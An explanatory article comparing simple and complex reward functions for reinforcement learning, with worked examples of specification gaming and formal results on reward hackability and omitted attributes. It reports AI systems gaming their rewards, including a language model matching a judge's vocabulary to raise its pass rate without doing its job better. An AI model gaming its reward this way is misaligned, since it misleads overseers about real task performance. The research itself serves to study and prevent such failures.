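# Are simple reward functions easier or harder to exploit than complex ones?

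## What "simple" and "exploitable" mean for a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives a number, its reward, for its actions and learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn more total reward. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. Somebody has to supply that rule, whether by writing a formula, counting the tests that a piece of code passes, or training a neural network to predict which answers people like. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs and robots, and now also use it to train large language models.

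A reward function rarely captures everything its designer wants, so an agent that pursues it hard enough can earn high scores through behaviour the designer did not intend. This is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming. Some researchers think a short, plain reward function leads to less of it than a long, detailed one, and others think it leads to more. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "simple" and "exploitable" each cover several properties.

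*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes two cases that seem to support opposite conclusions. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of doing the harder task of picking the block up and placing it, the arm flipped it over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. The reward specified too little. A fuller one would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

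In the other case, an agent steered a boat in the video game CoastRunners, where the goal is to finish a race quickly. The agent received a bonus for hitting green blocks along the track, which was meant to encourage it on the way. The best-scoring behaviour was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Here the reward seems to have contained too much, since a boat rewarded only for finishing fast would have earned no extra reward by circling.

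In the original reports, each case supports the lesson drawn from the other. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat agent trained on the game's own score, which rewards hitting targets but omits progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In the block case, the fault lay in a component added to help the arm learn. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave the arm partial credit for reaching and grasping the brick before stacking it, and they trace the flip to a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. They added partial credit because, with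 a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else, the arm never learned the full task from its ordinary starting position.

Anecdotes that either side can claim settle little. To use them as evidence one needs a sharper vocabulary.

### Policies, returns and proxies

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The return of one run is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because most tasks involve chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return, written J(π) for a policy π. Any reward function therefore ranks all the available policies from best to worst.

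*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight possible policies. The true reward is the reward function that would express exactly what the designer wants. The owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward gives 1 for each clean room. The proxy reward is the function that training actually uses. Suppose it gives 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the other rooms.

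| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 |
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

An optimum is a policy with the highest return under a given reward function. The true reward has one optimum, which is cleaning everything. The proxy has four, because all four policies that include cleaning the attic score 1. A robot that cleans the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen gains a point of proxy reward but loses a point of true reward. Behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward is an exploit.

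Optimisation pressure is how hard and how long training pushes a policy towards higher proxy reward. It matters because strong training can exploit flaws in the reward that weak training never finds. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer meant. Similarly, within a single run, true and proxy reward may rise together for a while before the true reward collapses and the proxy keeps rising.

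Nobody can observe the true reward directly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls it an idealisation, which experimenters approximate with independently written tests or expert review.

Some failures have little to do with the reward function. One simulated robot that was meant to walk learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which worked only because of a bug in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which generally need replacing, from loosely constrained environments, which usually need fixing. The boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environments define a task together.

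### What makes a reward simple

The most obvious measure of a reward function's simplicity is how much of what the designer cares about it includes. Each aspect of the outcome that the designer cares about is called an attribute, such as collisions or journey time for a self-driving car. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) treats missing attributes as a warning sign that a reward function needs further investigation.

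A reward function can have many terms, the components that the designer adds together, and still cover few outcomes. In a driving reward from the same work, one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes the car's own repair costs, so a single crash can trigger both. The fullest reward for the Lego arm had five terms, three of them fixed amounts for completed stages and two that varied smoothly with distance, but all five served one desired outcome, a stacked brick. A few terms can also cover many outcomes. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts with the outcomes that people care about, then looks for the least burdensome set of terms that covers enough of them.

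A reward can also be simple in the sense that the agent rarely receives it. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of all possible transitions (steps from one situation to another) that bring more than the base reward, which is typically zero. Rewards are sparse when that share is above zero but very small. The standard sparse reward is given only for final success, and partial credit along the way makes a reward dense. Sparse feedback is a separate property from having few terms, since the CoastRunners score rewarded only hitting targets but gave points throughout the run.

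A reward function can also be simple in the sense that it is small enough for a person to read and understand. Jenner and Gleave (2022) say in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that sparse rewards are often easy to interpret, since the reader only has to look at the few steps with a non-zero reward. But a dense reward can be just as easy to interpret, for instance when it takes only two values depending on which region the agent is in.

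Finally, a reward may be simple in the sense that it carries little information about what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes training signals for language models as lossy compression, because they reduce truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one score. Many different behaviours then receive the same score, and a valid proof may score the same as a fabricated argument. The description also applies to learned reward models, which are neural networks trained on human or machine judgments to output a reward. These networks are extremely hard to read, but they still count as simple by this measure.

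A reward function can become much harder to understand without changing how it ranks policies. Jenner and Gleave start with a simple reward on a grid of 100 squares, which is 1 on a goal square in the corner and 0 everywhere else. They then add a quantity at each step based on the distance to the goal. The new reward is much harder to understand and is no longer sparse. The ranking of policies stays the same because the additions (an instance of potential-based shaping) sum to an amount that depends only on where the agent starts, which no policy can affect. The two rewards therefore put the same pairs of policies in the wrong order. In a simpler example from Wahi, adding a constant to the true reward makes every score wrong but leaves every comparison between policies correct.

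A short reward function is also harmless when the goal itself is short. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing multi-step reward hacking, points out that winning at chess is clearly defined. A reward for winning can therefore capture everything that matters. StarCraft is nearly as clear, apart from unspoken assumptions such as a limit on how many actions a player takes per minute. In conversation or general computer use, it is hard to match a reward function to the designer's intention, and a one-line reward almost certainly leaves something out.

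### What makes a reward exploitable

"Exploitable" may mean only that an exploit exists somewhere. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable when they rank at least one pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. The attic reward and the owner's true reward are hackable by this standard, because the proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together and the true reward does the opposite. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is arguably too strict, since it also counts excellent behaviours that happen to earn little proxy reward, including complicated ones that training is unlikely to find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

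A designer may care more about the top of the ranking, and how much true reward would be lost if training succeeded completely. Under the definition in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), hacking occurs when, for every optimum of the proxy, some other policy scores lower on the proxy and higher on the true reward. The attic reward does not meet this definition, because one of its four optimal policies cleans the whole house. But the proxy scores that policy the same as one that cleans only the attic, which earns a third of the possible true return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the comparison further in one of its proofs, to the proxy's optimum and a reference policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a disagreement only when the loss of true reward exceeds some threshold.

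None of this settles whether training is likely to find the exploit. Wahi distinguishes the behaviours a training method could in principle produce from those a particular search discovers, and warns against assuming that exploits lie far from where training starts. In one production system, a language model acted as a judge and graded another model's explanations. A change to the graded model's standing instructions raised its pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change made the model adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, stayed the same.

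The same reward function can also be more or less exploitable in this sense depending on the learning algorithm. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, classes one common algorithm, RLOO, as efficient at finding shortcuts and another, GRPO, as tending to dilute them. Even the two grid rewards, which have identical rankings, may lead to different trained policies, because the added distance signal can make learning easier or harder.

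### The two positions

One argument for simple reward functions is that fewer things can go wrong. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that each shaping component (a term that designers add to speed up learning) gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. The Lego experiments support this with another failure besides the flipped brick. In that version, the arm would not stack the brick it held, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward arrived.

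The most recent support for the argument comes from language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training with reinforcement learning, describes a reward that gave one point for a correct answer and four for conduct, covering grounding, cost, redundancy and valid actions. The sum was easy to reason about and shaped better behaviour than correctness alone, but it also let the model collect the conduct points while neglecting correctness, since "looking like a good agent is easier than being a right one". *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in training on mathematics, the total reward rose while the accuracy of the answers fell, as the terms for format and length reached their maximum. A reward based on accuracy alone could not have risen while accuracy fell. Checking each term separately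 does not help, because *Multi-Reward Hacking* defines hacking as a property of the combined reward and not of any single part.

A person can also read a short reward function and try to work out before training what would score highest, which is often not possible with an elaborate one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that sophisticated reward functions have to refer to abstract concepts, which neural networks may have to learn, and that inputs built to fool those networks can make the reward wrong too.

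The opposing case starts from the variables that a short reward leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be highly undesirable. The system raises its score whenever it sacrifices an omitted variable to gain a little more of an included one, and nothing in the reward stops it from continuing. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, doubts that the claim is obvious in general. Maximising or minimising some variables probably does push others to unusual values, but an objective that only needs its variables at plausible values might not.

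Wang and colleagues apply the argument to current language models and call it the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. On this hypothesis, compression leaves blind spots where the true reward drops while the score stays high, and training pushes policies into them because high scores are easier to get there. They expect this to get worse as models grow more capable. The argument also applies to mechanical checks such as unit tests, since a model rewarded only for its final answer can guess or invent its reasoning. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* likewise gives an outcome-only signal as an example of poor design that amplifies failures. Yang and colleagues think sparse rewards are harder to hack, but even they acknowledge that coarse feedback can leave models right for the wrong reasons. Wahi is more cautious about compression, arguing that a single number can preserve the entire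 ordering a particular task needs, and that problems arise only when information is missing or misvalued and an optimiser can exploit it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that reward hacking may become more severe with more complicated reward functions, but also that a combination of several rewards may be harder to hack. These claims are compatible because combining several independent measures of the same goal, by taking their average or minimum, adds components to the reward function without adding anything new for the agent to pursue.

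The positions conflict when a designer considers adding a term for something the reward leaves out. If Russell is right, the new term constrains a variable that training might otherwise have driven to an extreme, but if Yang and colleagues are right, it gives training one more number to drive up separately from the others.

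## When a simplified reward can safely replace the full one

Whether leaving something out of a reward function creates an exploit depends on what the designer leaves out and which policies the agent can adopt. Skalse and colleagues study both conditions, and their example of a cleaning robot is small enough to check by hand.

We can write a reward as a list of values for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A policy's return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. The owner's true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The attic-only proxy is [1, 0, 0], so it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

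The proxy [1, 1, 0] ignores only the kitchen. If one policy has a higher proxy return than another, it cleans at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, which adds at least 1 to the true return. Skipping the kitchen loses at most 1. The policy with the higher proxy return is therefore never worse under the true reward, although it may tie. The attic-only proxy lacks this guarantee because the two rooms it omits are together worth more than the one it counts.

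A reward can also be simpler because it ignores differences in importance. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts clean rooms. The two least valuable rooms are worth 2.5 together, more than the kitchen's 2, so cleaning more rooms is always better under the true reward as well. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy fails because it gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom and 1 for the kitchen alone, while their true values are 2.5 and 3.

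Skalse and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that is only roughly right: omissions are harmless as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 0.8, and the proxy omits the kitchen. The kitchen is worth less than either remaining room, yet the proxy wrongly ranks the bedroom alone (1.5) above the attic and kitchen together (1), whose true value is 1.8. To be safe, the omitted value must not exceed the smallest gap between different proxy scores, which is 0.5 here. A reward with many finely graded values has small gaps, so a designer can safely drop very little from it.

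### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Two rewards form a hackable pair if they rank at least one pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, so ties do not count. Whether two rewards are hackable depends on the environment and on which policies the agent can adopt. The definition is symmetric, so it does not matter which reward is the proxy.

A pair of rewards is unhackable in two uninteresting cases. The rewards may be equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or one of them may be trivial, meaning every policy earns the same return under it. A trivial reward can never reverse the other reward's ranking of two policies, but it is useless for training. Skalse and colleagues look for unhackable pairs outside these two cases.

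Simplification is a narrower notion than unhackability. A simplification turns some of another reward's strict preferences into ties, reverses none of them and keeps all the existing ties. Counting rooms is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2], because that reward gives the eight policies eight different returns and counting merges some of them. Removing a term from a reward does not always simplify it in this sense. [1, 1, 0] has one term fewer than [1, 1, 1] and is unhackable while the robot cannot randomise, but it is not a simplification because it breaks the tie between the attic alone and the kitchen alone. [1, 1, 1] has no useful simplification that gives each room a fixed value, since keeping its ties means keeping the three values equal.

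### What changes when the robot can randomise

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or left it. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the pair of rewards is hackable after all. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, half the time, and another always cleans only the kitchen. Under [1, 1, 0], the attic policy scores 0.5 and the kitchen policy scores 0. Under the true reward, they score 0.5 and 1, so their ranking reverses.

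The room-counting proxy for [1, 1.5, 2] fails the same way. Always cleaning the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen 60 percent of the time earns 0.6 under the proxy but 1.2 under the true reward.

Good training would soon eliminate these poor policies, but the problem also occurs near the top of the ranking. A robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 99 times in 100, earns 1.99 under the proxy reward [1, 1, 0] and 2.99 under the true reward. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen earns 2 under both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.99.

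Rounding a reward has similar effects. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent on a line can move left, move right or stay. The true reward is a bell curve over positions, and the proxy is a step function that looks like a coarse version of it. At one position, moving left or right with equal probability earns more true reward than staying, but less proxy reward.

### Why every other proxy fails

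The general result rests on visit counts. The visit count F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in situation s, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum, over all situations and actions, of reward times visit count:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a)

Return is linear in visit counts. The reward function sets the reward for each visit to a state, and the policy determines how often each state is visited. The reward per visit doesn't change with the number of visits.

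For the cleaning robot, the quantities are the probabilities of cleaning each of the three rooms. Every policy is then a point in a cube, and the eight policies that do not randomise are its corners. All the points with the same return under a given reward lie on a flat plane through the cube. The planes for [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 0] tilt differently, so where a plane for one reward crosses a plane for the other, some points lie above one and below the other. Moving from the crossing to one of these points raises one return and lowers the other. There need be no such reversal if the robot is limited to the eight corners, but there always is one if it can use any policy in the cube.

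Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if a set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all slight variations of it, then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the set are equivalent on it. Through any policy inside the open set run two planes, one for each reward, containing the policies that tie with it. These planes must coincide, because otherwise some neighbouring policy would fall in a wedge where the rewards disagree. By linearity, the planes have the same tilt everywhere, so any two policies that tie under one reward also tie under the other. Since unhackability also rules out reversals, both rewards order the policies in the same way.

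The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, so the theorem applies to it. It also applies to the set of policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, but nothing about how the environment behaves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 theorem on missing attributes, by contrast, requires assumptions about diminishing returns.

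*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different proof. Suppose a small change to a policy would raise one return and lower the other. Making that change and making its opposite then give two policies that the rewards rank differently. The paper proves that such a change always exists unless one reward is trivial or both rewards rank policies identically. This proof does not require return to be linear, so it also covers agents that have the right reward but plan with a slightly wrong model of their environment.

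### Sets with finitely many policies

If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it (Theorem 2).

One can find a safe simplified reward by gradually changing the full reward into its negative and stopping at the first new tie. The full change would reverse every strict preference, and each one must become a tie before it reverses. For the cleaning robot, one can start from [1, 1, 1] and lower the kitchen's value. No strict preference disappears until that value reaches 0, where cleaning the kitchen ties with leaving it dirty. Below 0, the robot earns more by leaving the kitchen dirty, so [1, 1, 0] is the last safe proxy on that path.

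*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies they always do, so any useful reward either ranks the policies as the original reward does or reverses that ranking. The correction is minor and does not change the main conclusions.

Simplifications are rarer than unhackable partners because they must also preserve existing ties. By Theorem 3, a finite set of policies has a non-trivial simplification exactly when D′ ≤ D − 2, where D is the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and D′ is the number of independent directions that separate policies already tied under the reward. Each tie that must be preserved removes some freedom to adjust the reward. If only one degree of freedom remains, the designer can only scale the whole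 reward, which creates a new tie only at zero, where all the policies tie. A second degree of freedom lets the designer create a new tie without tying every policy.

Skalse and colleagues test this on an environment with two states and two actions, where each action leads to one of the states. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go to state 0, always go to state 1, stay put, and switch at every step. The four policies can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings. A simplification can give one pair of policies equal value, but giving three policies equal value forces the fourth to have that value too.

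One of the 12 orders ranks the policies, from worst to best, as "go to state 0", "stay put", "go to state 1" and "switch". One reward function gives them returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5, which merges the bottom two and keeps the rest of the order. But no reward function merges the middle two without making all four equal. A designer may therefore be unable to remove a distinction they consider unimportant without also removing others that matter.

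### What the theorem implies for short and long rewards

Theorem 1 applies equally to a reward with one term and a reward with fifty. If the agent can randomise, either is hackable unless it is trivial or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem therefore cannot show whether short or long rewards are safer.

A graded measure can distinguish between the proxies. For the randomising robot with true reward [1, 1, 1], we can calculate the most true reward that a change of policy could lose while still raising the proxy reward.

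| Proxy | True reward that a proxy-raising change can destroy |
|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | up to 2 |
| [1, 1, 0] | up to 1 |
| [1, 1, 0.9] | up to 0.1 |
| [1, 1, 5] | up to 1.6 |

All four proxies are hackable, but the possible damage varies by a factor of twenty. Adding the bedroom halves the possible damage, and adding the kitchen at nearly the right value removes most of the rest. Adding the kitchen at five times its value makes the proxy worse than leaving the kitchen out, because the robot can then abandon two rooms for a little more work in the third. In this example, extra terms help if their values are about right.

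Skalse and colleagues read the theorem as a warning about rewards for narrow tasks. They argue that a reward for one task is a proxy for everything else people care about, so it will be hackable. This suggests that rewards must encode broad human values or risk exploitation. They think encoding those values may be intractable and mention alternatives such as imitation learning, but they caution against strong conclusions. By their definition, even a longer reward is just as hackable if it still doesn't fully capture those values.

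The definition also leaves open whether training will find an exploit. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and that in practice people had usually avoided reward hacking with some care. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing two rewards are hackable is not enough to determine whether the trained policy will do good or harm.

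Because the definition is symmetric, it also counts excellent policies that earn little proxy reward. A simple policy of this kind is worrying because training may find it early, which leads people to trust the proxy, and then move away from that policy as optimisation continues. Complicated ones hardly matter. Skalse and colleagues propose weighting each reversal by the chance that training encounters it, but leave that to future work. They advise using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment.

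### Judging a proxy against a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that this standard is too restrictive because hardly any real proxy could meet it. They want a definition of hacking that excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. They also want it to specify how bad the outcome must be, since a mediocre result is not necessarily hacking.

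They meet both requirements by referring to a base policy, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind. This could be ordinary human driving for a traffic system, or a language model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does.

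In their traffic example, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is short total commuting time, and the proxy has a single term, average speed. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed tends to go with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars on average speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

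*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. In the cleaning robot example, it distinguishes two proxies that received the same verdict under Theorem 1. Suppose the base policy cleans each room with probability one half, for an average true return of 1.5. The proxy [1, 1, 0] has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward, and its worst optimum cleans two rooms, for a true return of 2, so it is not hackable. The proxy [1, 0, 0] has a correlation of 0.58, and one of its optima cleans only the attic, for a true return of 1, so it is hackable.

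Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on true reward. Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, π₀ for the base policy, and σ for the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. For any policy π that stays within the situations and actions the base policy sometimes visits,

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · ( [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

Returns are averages per step. The left side is the improvement in true reward over the base policy, and the right side is the improvement in proxy reward minus a penalty. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy's visit counts have moved from the base policy's, and it grows very quickly when the policy does things the base policy rarely did.

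The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder. In standardised units, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. A policy can gain from the remainder only by changing its visit counts, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that gain to the square root in the formula.

Applied to the cleaning robot, the bound gives these figures:

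| Proxy | Policy | Actual gain in true reward | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 0] | Always attic and bedroom, kitchen half the time | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| [1, 1, 0] | Always attic and bedroom, never kitchen | 0.5 | none |
| [1, 0, 0] | Always attic, other rooms half the time | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| [1, 0, 0] | Attic only | −0.5 | none |

Both policies earn the same reward under each proxy. The penalty for departing from the base policy separates them, because giving up the kitchen or the bedroom incurs the penalty without earning more proxy reward. With this penalty, optimizing even the crude attic-only reward improves on the base policy. The base policy supplies information about the other rooms that the reward lacks.

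Laidlaw and colleagues train on the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²), so a better-correlated proxy gets a weaker penalty. They tested this in five environments. In the language-model environment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Training on true reward |
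|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without the penalty always ended below the base policy, while training with it ended above, though the benefit varied. In the pandemic simulator, where the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions, the penalised policy closed only about a tenth of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. The penalty limits the damage from an omission by keeping the policy near familiar behaviour, but it doesn't add what the proxy leaves out.

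The penalty's effectiveness also depends on what it measures. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions. In the glucose simulator, slightly smaller insulin doses barely changed that measure, but over time they took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in visit counts detects this, because visit counts record where the patient ends up.

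For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the guarantee's bound never rises above zero. With a weak proxy, the guaranteed improvement is small at best. The correlation is also hard to know when the true reward is hidden. The table reports the best penalty strength for each environment, which the researchers could identify only because they had the true reward.

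In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the worst-case guarantee weak. They train the policy against the least favourable of all the rewards that have the given correlation with the proxy. Their bound is tighter, and for the robot that always cleans the attic and does the other rooms half the time, it guarantees a gain of 0.50, which equals the true gain. They also found that policies trained with the original method still visited situations the base policy had never reached. They traced this to too little training of the network that estimates the divergence, and training it more reduced the problem.

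One variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms. It gave the best worst-case results when that was true, but did less well when the true reward contained terms missing from the list. Missing terms hardly affected the general version. A designer's list of terms is therefore useful protection only if it is nearly complete.

### Larger policy classes and what a search finds

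Under both approaches, safety depends on which policies the agent can reach. A policy's gap is its proxy return minus its true return, with both on the same scale. Wahi proves that adding policies to a class cannot reduce its largest gap, because the original policies are still in the class. The proxy can therefore overrate a more flexible agent by at least as much as a less flexible one.

A search through the larger class may still miss the worst policy. A policy also doesn't have to move far from its starting point to exploit the proxy, as one of Wahi's examples shows. There are three possible outputs, all equally likely at first and all with a true reward of zero, and the proxy gives 1 point to the second. Shifting a little probability towards the second output widens the gap between proxy and true reward, while shifting most of the probability to the first, a much larger change, shrinks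 it.

In Wahi's numerical example with five outputs, the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, which together make up 4 percent of what the base policy produces. Under the base policy, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is about 0.93. Wahi then draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As the number of draws grows, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, because the draws more often include the rarest output, which has the highest proxy score. The strong correlation under the base policy did not prevent this decline, although a penalty on χ² would have been severe by then.

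A second proxy overrates the base policy's most common output, which is worthless. Its correlation with the true reward is about −0.43, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not count it as a proxy. Even within a tightly restricted family of policies, the true reward fell to about 0.04 while the proxy reward reached 0.87. Restricting an agent to familiar behaviour gives little protection when the reward's largest error is on something the agent already does often.

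## What happens to the attributes a reward leaves out

When the cleaning robot's reward left out the kitchen, the worst result was an uncleaned kitchen, because the robot could clean the attic without making the kitchen dirtier. Omissions do far more harm when attributes depend on the same scarce resource, such as money, time or screen space, because an agent can then improve the attributes in its reward by taking resources away from the others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much harm this can do.

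### A model with a shared budget

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person always prefers more of each attribute, so the true reward U, which the paper calls utility, rises whenever any attribute rises. A robot changes the state on the person's behalf, but it must keep a constraint function C at or below zero. C also rises with every attribute, so once it reaches zero, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

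The person can include only J of the L attributes in the robot's reward. This proxy reward rises with each included attribute and does not depend on the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the robot changes the state gradually, stays within the budget, keeps each attribute at or above its floor, and eventually raises the proxy reward as high as it can go.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement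 quality. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, which has plenty of diversity and well-being. As the system optimises, the true reward rises at first, levels off, and then drops below its starting point. It ends below that point whichever two attributes the designers reward.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot's changes eventually settle at a final state, every attribute the reward omits is at its lowest possible value in that state.

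If the recommender settled at a state where diversity was still slightly above its floor, it could lower diversity a little and use the freed budget to raise revenue. That would increase the proxy reward, which ignores diversity, so a recommender that optimises completely would not have stopped there. The argument holds however bad the exchange is, so the recommender will give up a great deal of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue.

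The theorem adds a condition to Russell's warning about omitted variables. The omitted attribute must use resources that an attribute in the reward could use instead. If it takes nothing from the shared budget, the robot has no reason under this argument to lower it.

Driving an attribute to its minimum is not always a bad result, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, the true reward is 2a + b, the budget requires a + b to be at most 0, and b cannot fall below −10. A robot rewarded only for a will lower b to −10 so that it can raise a to 10. The true reward is then 10, the highest possible under these constraints, so a robot that knew the true reward would do the same.

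The second theorem gives a condition under which leaving out an attribute must end badly. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of states that fit the budget and have a true reward of at least u is compact, which here means that it does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, completely optimising any proxy that omits at least one attribute can bring the true reward down to any chosen level or below, however low. This happens whenever the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough for the chosen level.

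The argument starts with the set of states that fit the budget and have a true reward of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy reward. If an omitted attribute in that state is above its floor, the robot can lower it and raise a named attribute, which gives a higher proxy reward than any state in the set. A robot that keeps approaching the maximum proxy reward must therefore leave the set, and every state within the budget but outside the set has a true reward below u.

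The condition is also necessary. When it fails, a robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while the true reward keeps returning to some fixed level. The 2a + b example does not meet the condition, because a can rise and b can fall forever while the true reward improves.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true reward gained per unit of budget spent on it. They prove that the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The proof also requires that the attributes contribute separately to the true reward and to the budget used, and that raising any attribute always uses budget at some minimum rate. As returns diminish, trades that were worthwhile at first become worse, but the proxy reward gives the robot no reason to stop making them.

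### How much each omission costs

The loss is easy to calculate in a small case. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

Suppose the true reward is the sum of four attributes, a + b + c + d, and a budget limits eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ to at most 4. All four attributes start at 0, which uses the whole budget and gives the highest possible true reward. No attribute can fall below −10.

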